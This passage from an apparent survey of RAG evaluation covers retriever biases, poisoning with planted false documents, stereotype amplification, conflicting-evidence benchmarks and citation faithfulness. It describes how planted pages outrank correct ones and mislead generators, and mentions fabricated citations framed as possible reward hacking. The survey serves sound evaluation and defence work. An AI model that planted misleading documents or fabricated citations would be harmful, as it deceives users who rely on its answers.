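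Retrievers put their raw scores on different scales, and $t$ makes them comparable. But $t$ also grows with the number of questions, so a large value can come from a small preference measured over many questions. Dividing $t$ by $\sqrt{n}$ corrects for this. A $t$ of 16.6 over 250 questions means the average difference is about one standard deviation, which is a strong preference.

The tests found four biases, in pairs where both documents contain the answer:

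- **Short documents.** The answering sentence alone scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its article.
- **Early position.** A document scored higher with the answering sentence at the beginning than at the end.
- **Literal matches.** A document that spells a name as the question does ("Seyhun") beat one that uses another form ("Houshang Seyhoun"). With short names in the questions, $t$ was 14.4 for one retriever and 16.6 for another.
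- **Repeated names.** Adding two sentences that mention the subject of the question raised the score more than adding two that don't, although neither pair of sentences helps to answer it. This was the weakest of the four.

A separate test replaced the sentence containing the answer with another sentence about the same subject. Most of the retrievers scored the document with the answer higher, but often with a smaller $t$ than for the four biases. The version of Contriever trained without labelled examples scored it lower.

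Some of these preferences are not faults in themselves. If two documents both answer the question, ranking the shorter one first may help the reader. A large $t$ also does not show that a bias causes many errors. Of the 60 retrieval failures the team examined by hand, 33 involved a long document and only two involved the answer's position.

### When surface features outweigh the answer

A preference for surface features does harm when it leads a retriever to favor a document that doesn't contain the answer. To test this, Fayyaz and colleagues made a pair of documents for each question. One gives the subject's name twice and adds a sentence that mentions the subject but not the answer. The other has the sentence with the answer in the middle, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the 250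 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

This is close to a worst case. In the video game example, eight of the nine sentences in the correct document describe a town in Nigeria, so its embedding should mostly reflect the town. Few real passages look like that. The result shows how badly a retriever can fail when several biases combine, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

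The team also gave single documents to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to measure the effect on answers. With the correct document, the models answered 93.6% and 88.0% of questions correctly. With the foil, accuracy fell slightly below the level with no document, because the models sometimes replied that the document did not contain the information. A third document added a false answer to the foil. Five of six retrievers ranked it above the correct document every time, and it reduced performance by 34% compared with no documents.

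So the generator lost the benefit of retrieval because the retriever preferred the foil, and the false sentence made its answers even worse. The 34% figure also applies only when the generator receives the false document alone. A real system with a $k$ of 5 or 10 might retrieve the correct document too.

### Whether rewriting the question removes the biases

Many products rewrite a question before searching. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reduces retrievers' biases, using six retrievers and 200 ColDeR pairs for each of four biases. When a language model simply rephrased the questions, the average size of $t$ fell by 53.9%, from 8.72 to 4.02. The number of combinations of retriever and bias with a significant effect fell from 21 to 13, out of 24.

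But rephrasing barely helped retrievers choose the correct document over the foil. The share of pairs in which they did so stayed at 0.0% for one retriever and 0.8% for another, and rose from 2.0% to 3.6% for a third.

The formula for $t$ suggests why. Suppose the four differences in the earlier example become −0.05, 0.35, −0.05 and 0.35. The mean is still 0.15, but the standard error is four times as large, so $t$ drops to 1.3 and the test no longer detects a bias. To check for this, Goyal and colleagues correlated retrieval scores with each feature. After rephrasing, the correlation with the answer's position was 373% stronger than its low baseline of 0.11, and the correlation with repetition was 112% stronger. They conclude that rephrasing mostly made the scores noisier. A benchmark should therefore report the mean difference and its spread as well as $t$.

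Another method, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary document that answers the question, then searches with that document's embedding. It raised the success rate against foils to 20.0% for one retriever, but only to 2.8% and 4.0% for the other two. The best result, 26.0%, came from a version that first trained the language model on the article behind each question. A working system could not do this, because it would have to know which article holds the answer before searching.

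### Preferences learned from training data

If rewriting the question doesn't reliably remove a bias, the retriever itself may have to change. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight language models as retrievers, four times each, on about 40,900 examples. The four training sets differed only in whether the documents held their evidence at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or equally in all three positions. Every model became best at finding evidence in the position its training emphasised.

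The Position Sensitivity Index measures this effect as 1 minus the ratio of the worst retrieval score at any position to the best. An index of 0 means that position makes no difference. On one benchmark, GPT-2-medium had an index of 0.592 after training on evidence at the beginning and 0.080 after balanced training. Across the position benchmarks, balanced training cut sensitivity by 56% to 87%. A retriever that is equally poor at every position would also have an index of 0, so the index should be read alongside the average retrieval score. GPT-2-medium's average also rose with balanced training, from 0.231 to 0.283.

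Training may also explain why some retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that the retrievers in earlier studies had all been trained on MS MARCO, a standard collection of questions with passages labelled as relevant. They mixed human-written passages with versions rewritten by Llama 2, then scored each ranking twice, counting only the human passages as relevant for a score $H$ and only the machine-written ones for $L$. Their measure is the difference relative to the average of the two:

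$$\text{Relative }\Delta = \frac{H - L}{(H + L)/2} \times 100\%$$

Negative values mean a preference for machine-written text. Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever scored +19.9 on a collection of scientific claims and +17.7 on Natural Questions. Afterwards it scored −25.5 and −22.6.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a wider comparison with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. They measured exposure, the share of the top results that each source occupies, with more weight for higher ranks:

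$$\mathrm{NDSR}_c@k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{source}(d_i) = c]\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

ΔNDSR is the human share minus the machine share, and it ranges from −1 to 1. If machine-written passages take ranks 1 and 3 of five, and human-written ones take ranks 2, 4 and 5, the score is −0.02 because the first rank carries enough weight to offset the larger number of human passages.

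Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, while the other eight gave mixed results. Three retrievers originally trained without such labels favoured it in 16 of 42 combinations before being trained on MS MARCO, and in 38 afterwards.

Both groups describe this as a consistent shift towards machine-written text, but the results in their tables are less uniform. Where a retriever already strongly preferred such text, training on MS MARCO often weakened that preference. In Xion and Nejdl's tests, one retriever's score went from −117.2 to −37.7 on the scientific claims, and another's from −95.6 to +7.4 on Natural Questions. More accurately, training on MS MARCO usually leaves a retriever with a preference for machine-written text, whatever it favoured before. Some scores are also fragile because they rest on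 few successes. One score of −75.9 compares success rates of 3.0% and 6.7% on 300 questions, or about 9 questions against 20.

It is less clear what the retrievers learn from MS MARCO. Machine-written passages in these datasets are often shorter, but the preference remained when Huang and colleagues lengthened them. An earlier theory was that retrievers favour text with low perplexity, which a language model can predict easily. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders and found that the more predictable passage got the higher score only about half the time. Huang and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between perplexity and retrieval scores, but the strongest was −0.033, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. They suggest that predictability is one of several surface features that happen to distinguish both relevant passages from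 others in MS MARCO and machine-written text from human text.

The machine-written texts in poisoning benchmarks may therefore reach the top $k$ more easily than human-written forgeries would. Training a retriever on machine-written text can also increase this bias. Contriever scored +96.4 for human text after training on human-written Natural Questions passages, but −49.7 after training on machine-written versions of them.

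### False documents and unreachable ones

None of these tests measures whether a retriever can tell a true passage from a false one. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) gave 12 retrievers and rerankers the start of a text and four possible continuations, one true and three with small factual changes. The retrievers typically chose the true one 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models they were built from chose it 60% to 70% of the time.

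Wu and colleagues infer that training for retrieval erodes factual knowledge. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because they scored the language models on the probability of each continuation and the retrievers on embedding similarity. The knowledge could still be in a retriever without affecting its similarity scores. Either way, the retriever gives a RAG system almost no protection against a false page that closely resembles a true one.

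A second test supports that conclusion. The team took questions that one retriever and one reranker had answered correctly and used GPT-4.1 to reword the true continuation to be as unlike the opening text as possible. Accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to about 30%. In a third test, they added 996 continuations from other questions to the original four, and the best retriever's accuracy fell only from 33.3% to 26.6%. Nearly all the difficulty was already there with four options, since the retriever could easily reject unrelated text but not near-copies with a wrong detail, although the team presents the result as sensitivity to the number of distractors.

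Some correct documents may be hard to reach with any question. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, call these blind spots and measure them with a Retrieval Probability Score. For a person, place or thing $x$ with a set of related topics $T_x$, the score is

$$\mathrm{RPS}_k(x) = \frac{1}{|T_x|} \sum_{t \in T_x} \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is in the top } k \text{ for } t]$$

Each search ranks the opening paragraph of $x$'s Wikipedia article among 800 candidates, and none of the others has a direct link to the topic in Wikidata. When $k$ is 50, a random ranking would succeed 6.25% of the time, and Contriever averaged about 11%.

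Contriever's failure rate on real questions may differ from 89%, because the searches use the opening paragraph of a related article, and the relation can be loose. Someone reading about Romanesque architecture, for example, doesn't necessarily need to find a particular Romanesque church. More usefully, the failures are predictable. A small model given only an item's embedding predicted its score with a correlation of 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the retriever, so an operator could identify the items a retriever is likely to miss before any user asks a question. When Taghavi and colleagues added background text about the hard-to-find items to the documents that mention them, top-10 retrieval scores on three benchmarks rose by an average of 4.5 points.

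### Three scores for the same ranking

The shop's three pages show how much the choice of metric matters. With $k = 3$, the planted page ranks first, the outdated policy second and the current policy third.

| Metric | Score for the current policy | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of evidence | 1 | False or outdated pages retrieved with it |
| Preference for evidence over a decoy | 0 | Whether either page would reach the top $k$ |
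| Share of exposure | 0.23 | Whether any page is correct |

The preference score is zero because the planted page outranks the current policy. The exposure formula gives the planted page 47% of the exposure, the outdated policy 30% and the current policy 23%.

Recall matters most for a question with one correct source. The preference score is better for diagnosing a particular bias. Measuring exposure requires only a label for each document's source, so it also works when no document is the correct one. For instance, grouping results by website would show how heavily a commercial AI search product relies on a few sites.

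### Viewpoint and demographic skew

For a contested political question, a left-leaning and a right-leaning article may both be accurate and still leave readers with different impressions. Recall is meaningless in this case unless the tester declares one of them correct. The tester can instead build a pool with equal numbers of articles from each viewpoint, check that each article could answer the question alone, and measure how much exposure each viewpoint gets in the top $k$ results. If the pool is uneven, the tester should compare each viewpoint's exposure with its share of the pool. Aiming for equal exposure is a value judgement, and equal exposure is a poor target where the evidence clearly favours one side.

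Testers can judge demographic skew by a firmer standard, because they can write questions whose only fair answer is "unknown". *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) used such questions from the BBQ benchmark. In one, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that reverse the stereotype. A system that made both errors equally often would score zero, so testers also need to measure accuracy.

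The corpus consisted of 64,142 sentences from nine datasets that pair stereotypes with their opposites. On gender questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a bias score of 10.0 percentage points without retrieval. Retrieving only from the stereotypes raised it to 24.0, and retrieving only from their opposites gave 10.2. All 16 models in the study had higher scores with the stereotyped collection. A corpus made entirely of such sentences is far more extreme than an ordinary one, so these figures show that documents can shift the answers but don't measure how much they do in practice.

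In *Bias Amplification in RAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of documents planted to strengthen stereotypes. They report the share of questions on which a model picks the stereotyped option, called the bias selection rate. They also report an amplification factor, which is the rate under attack divided by the original rate. All four models picked stereotyped options more often under attack, but the factor can be misleading when the original rates differ. For age stereotypes, one model rose from 5% to 50%, a factor of 10, while another rose from 20% to 90%, a larger increase but a factor of only 4.5. Reports should therefore give both rates beside the factor. The published rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests as few as 20 questions per condition.

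### From the ranking to the answer

A retriever scores each document separately, while the generator reads the retrieved documents together and may use some and ignore others. Retriever-only tests therefore can't show which document will determine the answer. Goyal and colleagues, who did not generate any answers, acknowledge this limit.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala found that four of five generators had their highest bias scores on gender questions with BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, even though it returned the smallest share of stereotyped sentences (46.0%, compared with 59.1% for Contriever). GPT-3.5, for example, scored 17.4 with BM25 and 9.8 with Contriever. The sentences that BM25 finds may resemble the questions more closely and so have more influence, though the study doesn't test this. Most of the differences are small, and only GPT-3.5's score with BM25 was clearly above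 its score without retrieval.

Skew can also arise after retrieval. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave each model 1,907 questions about US politics, each with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article on the same issue. They first had a model answer from each article alone and split these answers into separate facts. Software then marked the facts that only one side mentioned and that could sway a reader through selection or emphasis, even if true. The marking is uncertain because human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts qualified.

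The team used three measures to score the answers based on all three articles. Coverage is the share of the neutral facts that the answer includes. The bias ratio is the share of the answer's facts that are slanted. Selective bias is the share of each side's slanted facts that the answer reproduces. Coverage is necessary because a system can reduce the bias ratio by saying less. One training method cut a Llama model's bias ratio from 0.079 to 0.026, but coverage also fell, from 0.447 to 0.228.

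Lai and colleagues report that models amplify right-leaning slant more than centrist slant, but the evidence is weak. The gap was 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points in the four models they compared, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Regenerating the answers could move a side's score by up to 7 points, and several newer models reproduced centrist slant most. The evidence is clearer that models reproduce slanted facts from every side. In a test of eight models on 500 of the questions, the share reproduced ranged from 41% to 66%, depending on the model and the side. Every model received one article from each side, so counting the articles supplied would have shown no skew.

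## Experiments with documents that contradict each other

Lai and colleagues chose the three articles for each political question themselves, so no retriever affected what the models received. Most experiments on evidence conflict also replace the search results with a fixed set of documents. If the tester changes one document and the answer changes, the cause is either how the generator handles its documents or random variation between runs.

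To test how a model handles a document that contradicts its parametric knowledge, the tester first asks the question without any documents to learn what the model would answer. When the documents contradict each other, it helps to use facts the model can't know, such as details about invented people and places. Otherwise the model might pick the right document from memory without comparing the evidence.

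### Why sources disagree and how to answer

The right way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four causes and matches each with an expected response. The table applies these pairs to the online shop, with a few more invented pages.

| Cause | Pages the assistant receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | One gives 30 days for clothes, the other 14 days for electronics | Give both periods and what each applies to |
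| Outdated source | The current policy gives 30 days, last year's gives 60 | Answer 30, with or without a note that the period used to be 60 |
| Differing opinions | Two reviews, one calling the policy fair and the other calling it harsh | Report both views without taking a side |
| Misinformation | The current policy gives 30 days, a planted page gives 90 | Answer 30 and leave out 90 |

Cattan and colleagues distinguish ambiguous questions from disputes by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once. A customer can accept that a return policy allows 30 days for clothes and 14 for electronics, but not that the policy is both fair and harsh.

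A single accuracy score can't show which of the four cases an assistant handles badly. Suppose a test has one question of each kind. An assistant that always gives one answer, from the page it rates most reliable, could handle the outdated and planted pages but would fail on the ambiguous question and the dispute. An assistant that always lists every answer it finds would do the reverse. Both would score 50%, although the first needs to learn when to give several answers and the second when to choose one.

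Sometimes the documents don't show why they disagree. If the 30-day and 60-day pages have no dates, the assistant can't tell which is current. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a proposed RAG design, treats this as a separate case, in which the generator must name the competing values instead of silently picking one.

Researchers also disagree about when a system should abstain. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reuses Cattan and colleagues' questions but counts only abstention as correct for the ambiguous and disputed ones. These are 230 of the 458 questions, so on about half of the dataset, answers that Cattan and colleagues accept are marked wrong. Abstention seems the wrong target for ambiguous questions at least, because a customer with a shirt to return is better off with both return periods than with no answer.

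### A document against the model's own answer

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models respond when a document contradicts their own answer and one of the two is right. Its 1,294 questions cover drug dosages, Olympic records, news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each question came with an excerpt containing the answer. The researchers altered that answer to different degrees, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with alternatives that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd. Six models answered each question without the excerpt and then with it.

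| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

All six models usually accepted a correction when their own answer was wrong, but they differed widely in how often they gave up a right answer when the document was wrong. The overall accuracy score averages the success rates in these two situations. GPT-4o kept its own right answer 32.7% of the time and accepted a right document 90.3% of the time, which gives 61.5%. Llama 3 scored exactly 50%, the same as a model that always copied the document or always ignored it.

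Small errors were more dangerous than large ones because models were more likely to accept them. For one drug with a maximum daily dose of 30 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when an altered excerpt gave that figure, but 20 mg when the excerpt gave 300 mg. A benchmark that uses only blatant falsehoods will therefore make systems look safer than they are. Models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer, or when the prompt allowed them to use their judgement rather than required them to stick to the text.

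Adding four related documents had mixed effects. GPT-4o followed the wrong excerpt less often (38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%) and followed the correct one almost as often as before. Claude Opus was also misled slightly less often, but it followed correct excerpts 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the term "context compliance" for cases in which retrieved text determines a model's answer even though it conflicts with what the model learned in training. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, each with the relevant misconception as the only document. The model answered 15.0% correctly. They did not run the same questions without documents, so the result doesn't show how much the misconceptions lowered the model's accuracy.

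Chen, Qian and colleagues also ran a larger test, Epi-Scale, which pairs each of 2,250 questions with both a genuine context and an altered one. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini scored 84.9% on the genuine contexts, 63.0% on the altered ones and 44.7% with no documents at all. Since Gemini did better with the altered contexts than with none, many of them must have kept usable evidence for the right answer. The researchers acknowledge this and call Epi-Scale a controlled stress test.

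They also tried a five-step prompt. The model states the answer the document implies, states its own answer, compares them, isolates the premise in conflict and then decides. This raised accuracy on altered contexts to 78.1% but lowered it on genuine ones to 67.2%. If a share $x$ of questions comes with altered contexts, the new prompt does better only when

$$67.2(1-x) + 78.1x > 84.9(1-x) + 63.0x$$

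which requires $x$ to exceed about 0.54. Few operators have a corpus that bad.

A model can answer correctly in these tests by rejecting the false document, ignoring all documents, or finding other evidence in the text. To find the cause, Chen, Qian and colleagues inserted a false line into the model's reasoning, stating that there was no conflict and that it would trust the context. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while three Claude models barely changed, even though the five steps had also improved their answers. The inserted line works partly as an instruction, so Gemini's drop may come as much from following that instruction as from relying on its earlier reasoning.

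### Real search results that disagree

CONFLICTS, a dataset by Cattan and colleagues, contains 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic training independently labelled the type of conflict and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the label. Models can report the disagreement in their responses, which the multiple-choice format RAGStress used for its contradictory articles did not allow. A judge model, whose verdicts matched those of humans in 89 of 100 test cases, assessed whether each response handled the conflict as expected. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning.

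| Type of conflict | Questions | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type first | Model receives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Ambiguous question | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false source | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Differing opinions | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With the ordinary prompt, the model mishandled nearly two thirds of the disputes, typically by giving only one view or heavily favouring one, even though its overall score was 68.3%. Asking it to name the type of conflict before answering raised the overall score to 76.6%, and all of the net gain came from the disputed questions. Even the correct label helped less with outdated and false sources, perhaps because it doesn't identify which source is bad.

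Checking only for the right answer would also miss many errors. On the 228 questions with a single correct answer, 90.8% of the responses contained it, but only about 77% handled the question as expected. At least one response in eight therefore included the right answer but presented it badly. For example, one model gave both the correct release date of a television season and a wrong one, with a citation for each, as if both could be true.

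Naming the type of conflict is itself difficult. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated that task on 406 of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 61.3% right and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 70.0%, which fell to 66.7% when it was allowed to reason for longer. The paper also tested 11 "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing text, and they scored 50.0% to 67.0%. Publication dates had no measurable effect on these models' choices, which is worrying because one of the options is "outdated information".

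CONFLICTS has only five questions that involve misinformation, too few to measure how well systems handle it. Cattan and colleagues suggest the number is small because search engines rank false pages below the top results. Researchers who want to study many false documents have to create them.

### Several causes in one question

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) combines several causes of conflict in each question. Its RAMDocs dataset has 500 questions about names shared by more than one person or thing. On average, a question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and 1.7 are false or irrelevant. The team made the false documents by replacing the right answer in a real page with a plausible wrong one.

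In one example, the documents concern two people named Michael Jordan. They correctly give 1963 as the basketball player's year of birth and 1956 as a professor's, but they also give a false year, 1998, for the player. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and no false ones, in this case 1963 and 1956 but not 1998. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed on 32.6% of questions, GPT-4o mini on 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B on 20.6%. The same paper's debate system, MADAM-RAG, which Korn later tested under poisoning, raised these scores to 34.4%, 28.0% and 26.4%.

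The strict rule penalizes a missing answer as much as a false one. The results look better with partial credit, since about 69% of the answers that the Llama version of MADAM-RAG listed were correct. RAMDocs also tests more than how well a model weighs documents. A model can notice that two pages give different birth years for the same player, but if each year appears on only one page, the model can probably tell which is false only from its parametric knowledge.

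Constructed conflicts can also be too regular. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), which adapts RAMDocs to Chinese and English, reports that a simple set of extraction rules got a perfect score. When the researchers rewrote the documents to remove the obvious cues, their own multi-step system did worse than a model that answered in a single call.

*ConflictBank* (2024) covers conflicts caused by misinformation, changes over time and differences in meaning. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) calls it the largest benchmark of its kind but criticises it for reducing every conflict to a mismatch between two facts. A benchmark in that format cannot represent questions with two right answers.

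Papers that propose ways to resolve conflicts mostly borrow from such collections, and their test sets don't all measure the same thing:

- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, used ConflictQA, AmbigQA and 500 questions into which GPT-4o had inserted conflicts. In ConflictQA, the evidence contradicts parametric knowledge, so the team had to pair opposing passages to train their detector of conflicts between documents. On the 500 constructed questions, their system scored 73.8% on factual conflicts, 72.1% on outdated information and 60.4% on opinions.
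- Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, used ConflictQA, the multi-step questions of MuSiQue, and CRAG, which includes ambiguous cases. Their system answers, explains the disagreement or abstains, depending on how uncertain the combined evidence is. It resolved 51.2% of conflicts in CRAG's ambiguous part, compared with 35.2% for an earlier method.
- *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) leaves the decision to a person. It points to swapped names and to WikiContradict, a set of real contradictions in Wikipedia, as data for testing whether software can detect the conflict.

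Wang, Li and colleagues' system is designed to follow the documents whenever they contradict the model's own answer. This context compliance would make it fail on the misconception test wherever the model's answer was correct and the documents were wrong.

### What makes a model side with one document

A page's relevance to the question influences models more than careful writing does. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested models on real web pages with opposing answers. Models sided with a page substantially more often after a line was added declaring that it was about the question, while scientific references and a confident tone had little effect or a slightly negative one. The shop's planted page opens with the customer's own question, which may make the retriever more likely to select it and the generator more likely to side with it.

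The apparent authority of a source matters too. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, organisations and products. The tables in a pair differed in a single fact, such as a date of birth. The team measured how the probability of an answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources:

$$\mathrm{SP} = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

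Every pair appeared in both orders to cancel out any preference for position. All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers as sources over private individuals and social media users.

Repetition reversed this ranking. Schuster and colleagues paired a government table with conflicting social media data in three ways. Showing the social media table twice, attributed to two different users, moved the average preference by 33.9 points compared with showing it once. Attributing both copies to the same user moved it by 30.0 points, and showing a single table attributed to both users moved it by only 6.2. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the second source. Instructing them to ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

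Rewording can also increase the effect of repetition. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions with 15,058 web passages. In four models, distinct passages that opposed the model's initial answer reversed it in 63% to 68% of cases, while rewordings of a single opposing passage reversed it in 70% to 77%. These rates come from 200 questions, so the gap for any one model is uncertain, but rewordings were more effective in all four. With only one or two passages, distinct passages were more effective. The advantage of rewording also shrank when the model started with one passage from each side, though some smaller models still gave more weight to the rewordings.

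In Lee and Kim's poisoning experiment, near-identical false passages rarely led the model to give the false answer, which seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' result. Differences in design could explain this. Lee and Kim asked real questions and counted final answers, whereas Schuster and colleagues measured shifts in probability on invented facts, about which a model has little other information.

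The order of the passages had a smaller effect in Naphade's tests. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the passage that agreed with that answer came first. Asking a model which document influenced it cannot replace such experiments. When Naphade asked the same model to name the most influential passage, only 26% of its choices matched the passage whose removal shifted its answer most.

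### When a majority is worth following

In Naphade's tests, the models agreed with the majority of the passages on 68% to 73% of questions. That can be sensible. Suppose that only two answers are possible and equally likely at the outset, and that each source is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $a$ sources support an answer and $b$ oppose it, the odds that it is right are

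$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a-b}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and three independent sources against one, the odds are about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%. But if the three sources all copied the same forum post, they count as one, so the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%.

Wording doesn't show whether sources are independent. Paraphrased copies can look different, and two people who checked the same policy separately may write the same sentence. A tester who builds the document set knows where each text came from and can add copies while keeping the number of original sources fixed, as Schuster and colleagues did.

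Even a majority of independent sources can mislead when the conflict has another cause. Old pages may outnumber new ones because they have had longer to accumulate. For an ambiguous question, the less common answer is still valid. Wang, Prasad and colleagues took 200 questions with two right answers and increased the number of documents supporting one of them from one to three. Accuracy with an ordinary prompt fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to drop the answer with less support. Wang, Li and colleagues note that their own method may favour a wrong majority, because it scores each source partly on its consistency with the others.

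### Scoring the response

The basic measure is correct resolution, scored separately for each type of conflict $c$:

$$\mathrm{CR}_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\,:\,c_i = c} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ handles the conflict as expected}\,]$$

where $n_c$ is the number of questions of that type. Reports should give $n_c$ too. With the five misinformation questions in CONFLICTS, one response moves the score by 20 points.

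Benchmarks need a separate score for whether an answer discloses that its sources disagree. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) gives credit only if the answer states that the sources conflict and describes how. An answer that only cites insufficient information gets zero, which keeps disclosure separate from abstention.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, automate a similar check by splitting the response into claims and comparing each claim with every document. One score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The other averages, over all claims,

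$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

where $D^+$ is the set of supporting documents and $D^-$ the set of contradicting ones. Lower is better on both. A document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it, so an answer that reports both sides can score zero. On 100 disputed questions, about 51% of the claims from GPT-5.4 Mini had documents on both sides. The strongest instruction to be balanced reduced this by only about one percentage point.

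These scores suit disputes but not outdated or false sources. Of the shop's three original pages, one supports "You have 30 days" and two contradict it, so that answer scores 1 on the first measure and 2/3 on the second. "You have 90 days" gets the same scores. A response that listed 30, 60 and 90 days could score zero, the best possible score, although it is the wrong way to handle an outdated page and a planted one.

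Benchmarks should measure abstention separately on questions that the documents can't settle and questions that they can, because a system that always abstains gets a perfect score on the first kind but answers none of the second. Schuster and colleagues tested the first kind by adding the option "Can't be answered" to questions about conflicting, unattributed tables, where nothing favours either answer. Eight of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 10%, and only one gave it more than 50%.

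### What supplied documents leave out

Tests with a fixed set of documents measure how a generator handles conflicts, but not how often conflicts occur in use. Cattan and colleagues drew their questions from collections likely to produce disagreement, so the share of CONFLICTS questions with a conflict, 65%, is not an estimate for ordinary searches. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. To estimate the number of bad answers from these test scores, an operator would need to know how often each type of conflict occurs in the system's own searches.

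Testers can also leave out the evidence needed to resolve a conflict. Naphade omitted web addresses and publication dates to make the models rely on the text alone, so those experiments can't show whether a model would have preferred a newer or more official page. Short excerpts can also create conflicts. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues found search snippets with 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the years referred to different events in the company's history, so the team gave the models longer passages instead.

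## Tests of whether citations support and explain the answer

After choosing between conflicting documents, a system such as the shop's assistant still has to tell its reader where the answer came from, and it can get this wrong even when the answer is right. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists three ways an attacker can manipulate citations: making the system credit the wrong source, invent one, or correctly credit data the attacker supplied. Even without an attacker, a system can wrongly cite a page that supports the answer but played no part in producing it.

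| Answer | Page it cites | Fault | How a tester finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90 days" | A "2026 returns guide" that doesn't exist | Fabricated citation | Look for the page in the corpus |
| "90 days" | Current policy | Substituted citation, without support | Compare the claim with the page |
| "30 days", recalled from training | Current policy | Support without faithfulness | Change or remove the page and ask again |
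| "90 days", taken from the planted page | Planted page | Accurate citation of a false source | Compare the answer with the reference answer |

Only the first three rows are citation distortion, since the citation in the last row has both support and faithfulness.

Fabricated citations are the easiest citation errors to find in RAG, because software can check whether the cited page is among those retrieved. This is harder on the open web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were entirely invented, 27 had some details wrong, and four were cases of "identifier hijacking". The paper argues that checking the web address catches every type. That seems optimistic for identifier hijacking, if the term means that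 a real identifier belongs to another work, because the address would open normally.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a judge model to label each citation real, fabricated or unverifiable. A citation whose identifier leads to a different work counts as fabricated. The judge must have positive evidence before labeling a citation fabricated. It is instructed to ignore whether the source supports the claim, which needs a separate test.

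### Citation recall and precision

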